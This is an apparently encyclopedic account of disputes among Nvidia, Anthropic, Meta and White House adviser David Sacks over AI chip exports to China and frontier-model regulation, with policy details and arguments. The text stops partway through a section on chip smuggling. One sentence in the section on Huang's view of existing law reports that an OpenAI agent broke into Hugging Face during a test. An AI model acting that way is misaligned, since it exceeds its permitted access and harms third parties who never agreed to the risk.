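# Public clashes among AI industry leaders over regulation and chip export controls

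## The companies, the rules in dispute and the record of the quarrels

Since 2025 the heads of several leading American AI and chip companies have attacked one another in public over whether US firms may sell advanced AI chips to China and whether governments should regulate frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The best-known antagonists are Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and wants to sell to China, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic and wants the government to block such sales. Meta, the owner of Facebook, and David Sacks, an investor who became President Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, have each quarrelled with Anthropic over regulation.

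### How the parties earn their money

Nvidia is a hardware company that Huang founded with two partners in 1993 to make graphics chips for computer games, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). It turned towards AI after 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what a photograph shows. *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025) put Nvidia's share of the market for these graphics processors above 80%. Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Tesla all use Nvidia's processors, according to *Trump's Nvidia deal lays bare the contradictions in America's AI policy* (Goldman, 2025). Because it supplies competing AI developers, Nvidia has little reason to care which of them wins, and it gains whenever more buyers in more countries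 build more AI. China would be a very large buyer. Huang complained to investors in 2025 that the Chinese AI market, which he valued at $50 billion, was in effect closed to American firms. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) cites this remark as evidence of his financial incentive.

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models. Individuals subscribe, and businesses mostly pay by the amount of text the models process. The models are closed, meaning that customers never receive the trained parameters. Some of Anthropic's competitors are Chinese developers, who depend on whatever chips they can get. A ban on chip sales to China therefore hampers some of Anthropic's rivals without losing it any customers. Its interest in the regulation of frontier models is less clear, because those rules would bind Anthropic too.

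Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other services. It has not needed to sell its AI models to profit from them, and it has given many away as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. Meta cannot take back such a model once it is published, or see what people do with it. A law that held developers responsible for later misuse would therefore burden Meta's open releases more than Anthropic's services, because Anthropic can cut off a customer.

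Sacks was a partner at the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and a prominent fundraiser for Trump, who chose him in December 2024 for the new post of AI and cryptocurrency "czar", according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). Reuters reported on 26 March 2026 that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee and was stepping down. He kept an advisory role as co-chair of the president's council on science and technology. The first list of members, in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026), includes Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and nobody from Anthropic.

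### How chip export controls work

Export controls are US rules that forbid the sale of certain goods to certain countries without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for chips under a law Congress passed in 2018.

BIS defines the chips in question mainly by performance. Its central measure, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. BIS also considers how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory, because waiting for data slows a processor down in practice. Such limits give companies a reason to design chips that fall just below them, and Nvidia has done so more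 than once.

Companies can still export chips that require a licence if BIS approves their applications, and their chances depend on the review policy it applies. Under a "presumption of denial", the exporter should expect a refusal. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each application and may still refuse it. Much of the fighting over China policy has been about moving particular chips from the first policy to the second.

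### US policy from 2022 to January 2026

Before 2018, American firms could sell a wide range of chip products and services in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The present regime dates from October 2022, under President Joe Biden. The Bureau of Industry and Security added advanced computing chips to the control list and required licences for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, as described in its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Suppliers also needed a licence to equip any factory in China that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with a presumption of denial if the factory was Chinese-owned. The bureau's stated reasons were chiefly military, but it also cited state surveillance and human rights abuses.

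Under those rules, a Chinese buyer could still try to get chips through a third country. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration responded with the "diffusion rule", which sorted the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely. Countries already under restrictions, such as China and Russia, stayed under them. Everyone else, including Mexico, Poland, Switzerland and Israel, got a cap on chip imports, which a government could negotiate upwards. The law firm Steptoe noted in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* that the rule would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, which are a model's trained parameters.

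Nvidia attacked the rule in a blog post the day it was announced. Goldman thought the tone unusual for a company that had mostly left such arguments to trade associations and had spent just $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two main reasons: the burden on American companies and the offence to dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. The same announcement warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, so the withdrawal was hardly a general retreat from controls.

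The administration had just tightened the export controls. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weaker version of its best chips, to comply with the Biden-era limits. After the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, officials considered restricting the H20 too. Goldman described how, within one week in April 2025, the White House reportedly shelved the plan after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago resort, but the restriction then went ahead and Nvidia announced a charge of about $5.5 billion tied to H20 exports. Three months later the government reversed itself and said it would approve H20 licences, according to *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, from the trade publication Built In.

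On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. By the measure BIS uses, the H200 is six to seven times as powerful as the H20. Trump called the payment a tariff, and the new export policy came with higher US tariffs on chips with the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

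BIS put the decision into force on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips scoring below 21,000, with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them.
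- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may come to no more than half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States.
- The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers, so that barred parties do not simply rent the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must check samples from each shipment before it leaves.

More powerful chips, Nvidia's Blackwell line among them, stayed under the presumption of denial.

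Permission to sell the H200 to China did not quickly lead to sales. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that an enforcement official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had not yet sold any there. BIS issued a further chip rule in November 2026. In the year from January 2025, Washington had adopted and dropped a worldwide licensing scheme, blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, and then allowed sales of the much stronger H200. These reversals gave executives reason to think that a well-placed argument might change the next decision, which could be worth billions.

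### What regulating frontier models can mean

People who argue about "regulating AI" often have quite different laws in mind. A leader who asks for regulation may want only disclosure, while critics respond as if he had asked for licensing. Disclosure laws are the lightest kind. They require a developer to publish how it assesses dangerous abilities in its models, or to report serious incidents, but let it decide what to release. A stricter law requires testing for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon, possibly by a third party, but still leaves the release decision to the developer. The strictest version lets a public authority block a release, as drug regulators can with a new medicine. For an open-weight model, that power has little effect unless officials use it before publication. Every version also needs a rule about whom it covers, and lawmakers often use a compute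 threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the duties apply. In the United States, people also disagree about preemption, the overriding of state laws by a federal one.

### The main clashes, January 2025 to December 2026

- 13 January 2025: Nvidia attacks the diffusion rule on its company blog.
- May 2025: Nvidia disputes Anthropic's account of chip smuggling into China.
- June 2025: Huang, at a technology fair in Paris, rejects Amodei's views on AI's dangers and its effect on jobs.
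- July 2025: Amodei denies that Huang has described his views correctly.
- October 2025: Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms under it, and Amodei publishes a reply.
- November 2025: Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the same accusation after Anthropic reports a Chinese hacking campaign that used Claude.
- 20 January 2026: Amodei condemns the H200 decision at Davos, in an interview for Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).
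- 14 September 2026: Sacks dismisses fears of AI as overblown in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.
- 16 September 2026: Stanciuc (2026), in *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, reports a split between Huang and Amodei at a software conference.
- 16 September 2026: Sacks suggests that someone staged an Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.
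- 29 September 2026: AI company leaders sign the accord, a voluntary statement of safety principles, at the White House.
- 2 October 2026: Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*, relays an account of a confrontation between the two men.
- November 2026: Huang resigns amid a scandal over his relationship with a woman whom reports link to Chinese intelligence, and returns 11 days later; Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China in the interval.
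- 1 December 2026: Huang defends chip sales to China in remarks for two House committees.
- 3 December 2026: Senators question Huang about smuggling, in a hearing that Hendrix (2026) published as *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

### Interest, belief and posturing

Such hostility can come from conflicting interests, different beliefs or posturing. Interests conflict when a policy would make one company richer and another poorer. Beliefs differ when two people expect different results from the same policy and would still disagree if neither had money at stake. Posturing is speaking to an audience, whether voters, officials, investors or possible recruits, in stronger terms than the speaker's own conduct supports.

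The dispute over the H200 probably involves commercial interest, a disagreement about what a ban would do, and an appeal to an audience. A ban takes a product away from Nvidia, while Anthropic loses no sales and Chinese developers have less computing power. Huang and Amodei also make opposite forecasts. Huang expects a ban to drive China into building a chip industry that will compete with America's, and Amodei expects the chips to endanger national security. Either could be right, regardless of who profits. Both were also speaking to an audience. Amodei compared the sales to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons in an interview with Bloomberg's editor-in-chief at Davos, five days after the rule took effect. Huang made his case to Congress in the week when he had to answer for smuggling.

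Some observers attribute these positions to financial interest. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that AI labs urge Washington to adopt export controls because they want protection from competition. The labs do have that interest, but it may not explain Anthropic's position, because someone who sincerely thought AI dangerous might well start a company like Anthropic and would quite likely favour controls too. The same difficulty arises with Huang, since a man who believes in selling computers to the whole world would be a natural person to run Nvidia. When belief and profit favour the same policy, an observer cannot tell from a speech which of them motivates the speaker. Observers can learn more when the two conflict, as when a company backs a rule that will cost it money or signs a deal that fits poorly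 with its leader's warnings.

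## Huang's case for selling chips to China and passing no new AI laws

Huang's case for selling chips to China begins with the claim that China already has enough computing power to do the things that supporters of a ban fear. He made the case at greatest length in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said China makes 60% or more of the world's mainstream chips, has half of the world's AI researchers, and has so much electricity that fully powered data centres stand empty. The electricity matters because AI work divides easily among many processors, so a developer with weaker chips can compensate by running more of them. Chinese factories cannot make the most advanced chips, but Huang rates their output as roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which he said developers had used to train most of today's models.

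If he is right, a ban mainly changes who sells the chips. At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, Huang said the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to move faster, and concluded, "All in all, the export control was a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). He worries most about Huawei, the Chinese electronics firm that makes the Ascend AI chips. With Nvidia gone, Huawei faces no strong foreign competitor in the world's second-largest computing market. It can use the money and experience it gains there to improve its chips and then sell them abroad. In remarks for two House committees on 1 December 2026, Huang said, "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G" (EconoTimes, 2026, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*). He was referring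 to mobile network technology, where Huawei became a leading supplier while the United States had no large equipment maker of its own.

Huang seems to care most about which chips programmers write for. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, software that developers use to write programs for them, and moving a program from CUDA to another company's chips takes time and money. Huang compared this to the x86 design for computer processors, which has lasted for decades largely because so much software depends on it. Chinese developers also publish more open-weight models than anyone else. As long as they work on Nvidia's chips, their models run best on those chips, so a company in India or Kenya that downloads one has a reason to buy American hardware. If the developers move to Huawei's chips, the company has a reason to buy Chinese hardware instead. Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome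 for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

Supporters of chip sales often add that Chinese revenue pays for American research. Huang made a much vaguer claim in the interview, asking Patel to accept that any additional sale helps the American technology industry. This is the weakest of his arguments, and he does not rely on it much. Nvidia's research does not seem to be short of money. When Patel asked why the company did not develop several quite different chip designs at once, Huang said that it could. "It's just that we don't have a better idea," he said. He also said that Nvidia had a shortage of processors to sell. If so, a chip sold in China may be one that another customer would have bought.

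### Whether Huawei would fill the gap

Patel noticed a tension between Huang's claim that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are far better and his claim that China would build the same AI without them. Huang saw no contradiction, because without a better choice, you "take the only choice you have". His answer explains why Huawei gains customers under a ban, but it does not show that Chinese developers end up with as much computing power as they would have had with Nvidia's chips.

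The effect of a ban on selling Nvidia's chips to China depends on what limits Huawei's sales. If Huawei could make many more chips and lacks only buyers, Chinese customers who cannot get Nvidia's chips will order Huawei's, and the ban will reduce Nvidia's revenue without slowing anybody down. If Huawei already sells every chip its factories can make, Nvidia's chips would add to the supply, and a ban would leave Chinese developers with fewer chips. Patel favoured the second account. He cited estimates that China could produce only about a tenth of the computing power that the United States has, and he put the performance of Huawei's 910C chip at between a third and a half of the H200's. Huang replied that the Chinese "use twice as many", but they can do that only if manufacturers can produce enough chips. He also said that Huawei had shipped millions of chips and had just had the best year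 in its history. Either account would predict a record year, though, because a company with a captive market will sell whatever it can make.

Patel also doubted that Nvidia's software locks customers in as firmly as Huang believes. He pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and that Chinese rivals caught up with Tesla and Apple even though both had sold excellent products in China for years. Huang answered that people can change their brand of car in a day, while Anthropic's engineers had to work hard to use other chips. Both men are probably right about different customers. A leading AI developer can afford the engineers it needs to switch, and has good reason to, because a second supplier gives it bargaining power. A hospital or a small software firm will more likely use whatever works without extra engineering. Huang is therefore more likely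 to be right about the countries that will import AI than about the Chinese laboratories that build it.

Huang was evasive about the security risk of selling chips to China. Patel's example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic withheld it from general release so that other companies could repair the flaws first. A Chinese developer with more computing power might have reached that point earlier and given no warning. Patel asked Huang to acknowledge this risk of chip sales, leaving the benefits aside, and Huang replied by describing the downsides of giving up the Chinese market. He did agree that it would be bad if Chinese companies found the flaws first. He proposed that American and Chinese researchers talk to each other and agree on what nobody should use AI for. Such talks may well be worth having, but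 the United States could hold them with the ban in place.

### What Huang concedes

Huang accepts some limits on chip exports. "Nobody's advocating all or nothing," he told Patel, and he wanted Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two generations after Hopper, to be abundant in the United States. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) said that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He called compliance with export rules essential to national security and admitted that until recently he had not seen clearly enough where Nvidia stood in geopolitics. At the hearing, he argued that American companies should be free to sell older generations of their technology abroad if the government permits it. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, reported that Senator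 Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called that position "totally unacceptable".

These concessions seem compatible with calling the controls a failure, because a person can want to keep the newest chips at home and still believe that the ban on older ones has backfired. Washington adopted roughly that policy in January 2026.

Huang's reasons for selling older chips to China apply just as well to new ones. If cheap electricity makes up for weaker processors, then withholding Blackwell achieves little. If a Chinese developer who can't buy an H200 turns to Huawei, one who can't buy a Blackwell chip should do the same. To justify keeping the best chips at home, Huang has to believe that better chips give their owner a real advantage, and he evidently does. He told Patel that Blackwell was fifty times as good as Hopper and that the United States had a hundred times as much computing power as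 anywhere else. Both numbers may be exaggerated, since he sells the chips, but if they are even roughly right, China cannot close the gap by using more old chips. The H200 is itself a Hopper chip, and Huang credits that generation with training most current models. His own statements therefore support much of his opponents' case for withholding the H200.

Huang could still defensibly argue that a lead in the newest chips protects American security, and that selling chips one or two generations old reduces that lead only a little and keeps Chinese programmers on CUDA. The dispute would then be about how old a chip must be before the commercial benefit of selling it outweighs the help it gives to Chinese AI. He has not offered a way to decide this, saying only that policy needs nuance and that the government should set it.

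### What Nvidia stood to gain or lose

Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was 95% when Biden took office in January 2021 and 50% by May 2025. In October 2025 he put the figure at zero. "I can't imagine any policymaker thinking that that's a good idea," he said (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). Because these are shares of the Chinese market rather than of Nvidia's revenue, they measure what the company lost to competitors and to the rules, but not how much it depends on China.

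The largest single loss on record is Nvidia's $5.5 billion charge of April 2025, for unsold H20 chips that it suddenly needed a licence to sell. That is about a ninth of the $50 billion at which Huang valued the Chinese AI market.

Nvidia then worked hard to return to the Chinese market. According to Fortune (2025), Huang met Trump on 3 December 2025 and separately held a closed-door meeting with the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Five days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. One critic of the visit said he did not blame Huang for pursuing his interests but would not go to him for objective advice on the subject. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race*, Brown also quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, who wanted Huang to explain in public why Nvidia would favour Chinese manufacturers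 over American companies that needed the same chips. Huang appeared before the committee exactly a year after the closed meeting.

Nvidia has earned very little from the permission so far. Hong, a reporter for the Korean outlet Digital Today, wrote that in April 2026 the company had yet to record meaningful revenue from H200 sales in China, partly because American officials were slow to approve them. Shipments have begun, but they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July. EconoTimes, which took this figure from the company's earnings call, also reported a charge of $0.4 billion on the H200 in the first half of the financial year.

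The US government also takes its 25%. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia's filing describes this as a tariff on licensed H200s when they enter the United States. If Nvidia sold $50 billion of these chips to China, a quarter would be $12.5 billion.

Chinese restrictions are one reason for the poor sales. Nvidia said in the same filing that they had left it unable to sell all the H200s for which it had American licences. This is awkward for Huang's argument, which assumes that Chinese developers will stay with American technology if Washington lets them buy it. If Beijing stops them, Huawei gets its protected market whatever Congress decides. Huang can answer that American bans brought this on. He said something similar in April, that the controls had pushed the Chinese industry towards its own designs, though it was "not too late". If he is right, lifting the controls now would gain less influence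 over Chinese developers than keeping the market open in 2022 might have done.

### Why Huang thinks existing law is enough

Huang's public statements on regulating AI have varied. In June 2026 he said that AI needed some government regulation and safety standards (Fortune, 2026). On 15 September, at the Dreamforce software conference, he said "We don't need any new laws". Two days later, at a meeting in Scotland hosted by King Charles, he told reporters that governments should add new laws where they turn out to be needed. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Regulate the products*, he argued there that AI is a technology and that governments should regulate the products that contain it. Medicine, transport and entertainment already have their own rules, which would apply to an AI system in a hospital or a car.

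On this view, frontier models need no special law. Relying on existing regulators works reasonably well for an AI that reads X-rays, because a medical regulator already exists to check it, but less well for a general model that a criminal uses to write malicious software, because that model belongs to no particular industry and no existing regulator has the job of examining it before release.

Huang trusts companies with that examination because he sees AI safety as an engineering problem. *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ — каже Дженсен Хуанг з Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article, gives a fuller account of his Dreamforce talk. Huang said there that AI is a complicated computing system built by people, so making it safe is a job for engineers, not lawyers. In his view, a company that doubts its product can decline to release it, and market forces give it a reason to do so because customers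 will not want a bad product. He rejected the idea that companies must choose between speed and safety, and told them to go as fast as they can but to pause if they lose control.

His model for this is Nvidia. In a September interview with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, he said that 80% of Nvidia's research effort goes into verification, meaning checks that a chip does what its designers intended. He thinks AI developers put about 80% into new abilities and 20% into evaluating safety, and that they should gradually reverse the ratio. The Chinese journalist 董 reports these figures in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*. This is a serious criticism of the laboratories, and some people who want new laws would agree with it.

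The market works unusually well for chips. If Nvidia ships a faulty processor, the customer who paid for it suffers, complains and may buy elsewhere, so Nvidia has a strong reason to test thoroughly. But AI can also harm people who never bought it, which is the standard objection to relying on markets. If a model helps someone attack a bank, the bank's customers lose money while the model's own customers may be satisfied. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was this kind of victim when an OpenAI agent broke into it. The break-in also happened during a test, before there was a product for customers to reject. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems* (2026) notes that Nvidia now owns Hugging Face.

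Huang's answer is liability. He told Klein that companies that cause damage face civil claims and possibly criminal charges, and that the authorities should use the laws they have. If developers really could not contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", because the harm to humanity would be too great. Liability partly answers the objection, because a company that expects to pay for harm to strangers will take more care to avoid it.

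Liability has well-known limits, though. A court can make a company pay only what it has, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter damage that far exceeds the company's assets. Victims can sue only after they have been harmed, and they must prove which model was responsible. Huang's more drastic remedy, closing a laboratory, would require someone to have the legal power to close it over its owners' objections. A law that creates such a power is the strictest kind of AI regulation anyone has proposed.

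According to 冷眸 (2026), in *黄仁勋最新访谈*, Klein asked Huang whether rivalry might make it impossible for a company to slow down on its own. Huang rejected the idea, and TechSpot quotes him as saying that these are "companies with agency", fully able to hold back a product they think unsafe. Each company can do this, but a careful developer that waits six months does not stop a careless competitor, and it may lose customers to that competitor in the meantime. According to 董, Huang said that he did not oppose regulation as such but objected to developers who claim to have lost control of their technology and then ask for exemptions from antitrust or product liability law.

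Huang's comparisons tend to support the case for AI laws. In Scotland he said that releasing an AI system too early was no different from releasing a car or an aircraft engine before it was ready, and that proper testing was "good old-fashioned engineering". In the United States an aircraft engine needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before an airline can fly with it, and cars must meet federal safety standards. Engineers do the testing in both industries, but the law specifies what they must test and bars the sale of products that fail.

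The same is true of his suggestion that outside assessors examine AI laboratories much as auditors examine a company's accounts. He made it on the All-In podcast, according to Huxiu's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026), a Chinese write-up of his appearance. He backed auditors again in the interview with Klein, as Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'*. This is close to the third-party testing that Anthropic and others have asked for, so the two sides may be nearer than their speeches suggest. But federal law has required American public companies to hire auditors since the 1930s. Without a similar law for AI, an assessor could inspect only those laboratories that chose to let it in.

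## Amodei's case for keeping advanced chips from China

Amodei agrees with Huang that better chips give their owner an advantage. He thinks the advantage may soon be so large that the United States should not sell China advanced chips or the machines that make them. He has made this case in three long essays since January 2025, and his proposals have changed more than his reasoning.

### From computing power to a ban

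Amodei starts from scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more computing power. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, the first of the essays, he wrote as an illustration that a model costing $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

DeepSeek seemed to undermine this argument because its models came close to the best American ones at a lower cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published at about the same time, presented the company as evidence that controls might be speeding up Chinese AI by forcing engineers to be efficient. Amodei argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling, by his guess about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek was roughly on that trend. He said developers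 put the savings into smarter models and spend as much as before, or more, so a company with more chips still ends up ahead. He added that DeepSeek itself had many advanced chips, reportedly 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, perhaps a third to a half of what a major American developer had.

Amodei expects AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes a model that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could work alone for weeks on anything a person can do through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In his earlier DeepSeek essay, Amodei estimated that building such a model would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

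Amodei thinks a country with powerful AI would win almost any contest against one without it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagined a country with 100 million AI geniuses, 10 million of them assigned to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture and so on. He suggested that an opponent three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably deter the leading country, because a powerful enough AI might find a way to locate submarines. That country could also use its AI to design the next one and pull further ahead. He thinks AI would remove a limit on repression in dictatorships, where rulers now depend on people who may refuse an order.

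Chips are the one ingredient China lacks. It has talented engineers and plenty of electricity, but Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. This could be true even if Huawei ships millions of chips, as Huang says, because Nvidia's chips are more powerful and Nvidia also sells a great many. If the estimate is about right, Washington can keep China from building a "country of geniuses" for a while just by blocking chip sales.

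Amodei wants the delay to keep China from gaining a military lead and to make AI development safer. He thinks China might gain that lead even if it only caught up in AI, because it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. A lead of a few years would also, in his view, give democracies time to build AI more carefully. In a February 2025 interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Schneider asked him how this fitted with his old warnings about an AI race. Amodei said the two "aren't really opposed".

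A reader can accept Amodei's technical forecast and still doubt his political argument. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls that argument strange because Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the likeliest victims of Chinese repression. A government can oppress its own citizens without attacking other countries, so to justify a ban on security grounds, Amodei also has to believe that China might use its AI abroad. He points to China's aggressive conduct toward other countries, but he relies more on the stakes, which he thinks are too high to take the chance.

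### Why the timing matters so much

Amodei's case depends most on the premise that the decisive period is short. He wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period was "very likely to be within those next several years". He does not believe a ban could hold China back longer than that, because "on longer timescales, they will build their own chips".

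Suppose a ban keeps China short of good chips until 2032. If the "country of geniuses" arrives in 2028, the United States and its allies have it to themselves for about four years. If it arrives in 2036, China has its own chips by then, and both sides may reach it at about the same time. The United States would have given up a decade of sales, and Huang's worry about Chinese programmers moving to Huawei would look much more serious.

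Amodei says in a footnote that he would oppose sales even if powerful AI were much further off. He argues that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, so selling it chips would only give it a boost in the meantime. This is a reason to think the ban does little harm, but a much weaker reason to think it achieves much, because a boost matters less in years when nothing decisive happens, and a chip sold in 2026 would be obsolete long before 2036. Amodei also assumes that a ban does not make China build its industry faster, but Huang thinks it does.

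In January 2025 Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. In June 2026 he wrote that it was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two, which means 2027 or 2028. His date slipped by about a year in seventeen months, which is not bad for a forecast of this kind. In the meantime Anthropic had built Mythos Preview, and he regards its skill at finding software flaws as proof that AI models now have strategic importance. The short period is probably easier to believe in now than when he first wrote about it, though he still allows that AI may advance far more slowly than he expects.

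Anthropic has become more cautious in its claims about the value of a lead in AI. In April 2025 it told the Commerce Department that the first nation to develop powerful AI "will gain a decisive strategic advantage". By May 2026 it was warning against the idea of a race with a finish line. It described an ongoing contest in which a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". On the later view, a lead is valuable but may not be decisive, so officials have more reason to weigh it against the ban's drawbacks.

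Huang did not accept that there was a critical period. When Patel mentioned a "few critical years", he asked, "What is the critical year you're talking about?" He then said that if the coming years were critical, the world's AI models had better run on American technology. When Patel asked how that would stop a Chinese model from attacking American software, Huang said there was "no guarantee either way".

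### The coalition and the two bills

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies form a coalition around AI. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely, deny them to adversaries and defend one another. They would also coordinate their safety rules, including the model testing he wants in the United States. He hopes that other countries would want to join enough to meet the coalition's standards, and that the whole world might eventually join. As a first step, he backed two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH.

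The MATCH Act would ban sales anywhere in China of certain essential chipmaking machines, chiefly the immersion lithography systems that print circuits onto silicon. It would also cut off every plant run by five Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and SMIC, from foreign equipment, servicing and technical support, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a sponsor of the bill. The bill mainly targets ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon in Japan, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, because Chinese factories can buy from them what American suppliers may not sell.

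The bill would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching restrictions. If they did not, BIS would have to extend American jurisdiction to all their chipmaking tools built with American technology, according to a summary by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that legislators had removed a blanket ban on one type of etching machine but kept the core of the bill. A version submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would also accept allied policies "having the same practical effect".

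MATCH addresses a weakness in Amodei's argument. A ban on selling chips to China will soon stop working if China makes its own within a few years, and keeping chipmaking machines out of Chinese factories would make the ban work for longer. But the bill fits awkwardly with his coalition, in which each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". Dutch and Japanese officials might reasonably feel that Washington would show little respect for that authority by giving them a 150-day ultimatum.

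Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 6875* (2025), on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill would apply to chips at least as capable as the H20. Exporters would need individual licences to sell these chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, and existing authorisations would end, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology*.

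Congress would review these licences much as it reviews arms sales. Mast's committee and the Senate Banking Committee would have 30 days to examine a licence and could block it, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026), which also reported that Sacks opposed the bill. Mast's committee advanced it on 21 January 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). Under OVERWATCH, H200s could still go to China whenever Congress let a licence through, so the bill falls well short of the complete refusal that Amodei wants.

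### Baby bumps and lobsters

The two companies had first quarrelled in public a year earlier, over smuggling. On 29 April 2025, about two weeks before exporters had to comply with the diffusion rule, Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to keep the rule and tighten it. Under the rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic wanted more money for enforcement and a lower limit, because smugglers could place many orders just below the existing one. In a blog post the next day, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), the company wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed graphics chips "alongside live lobsters".

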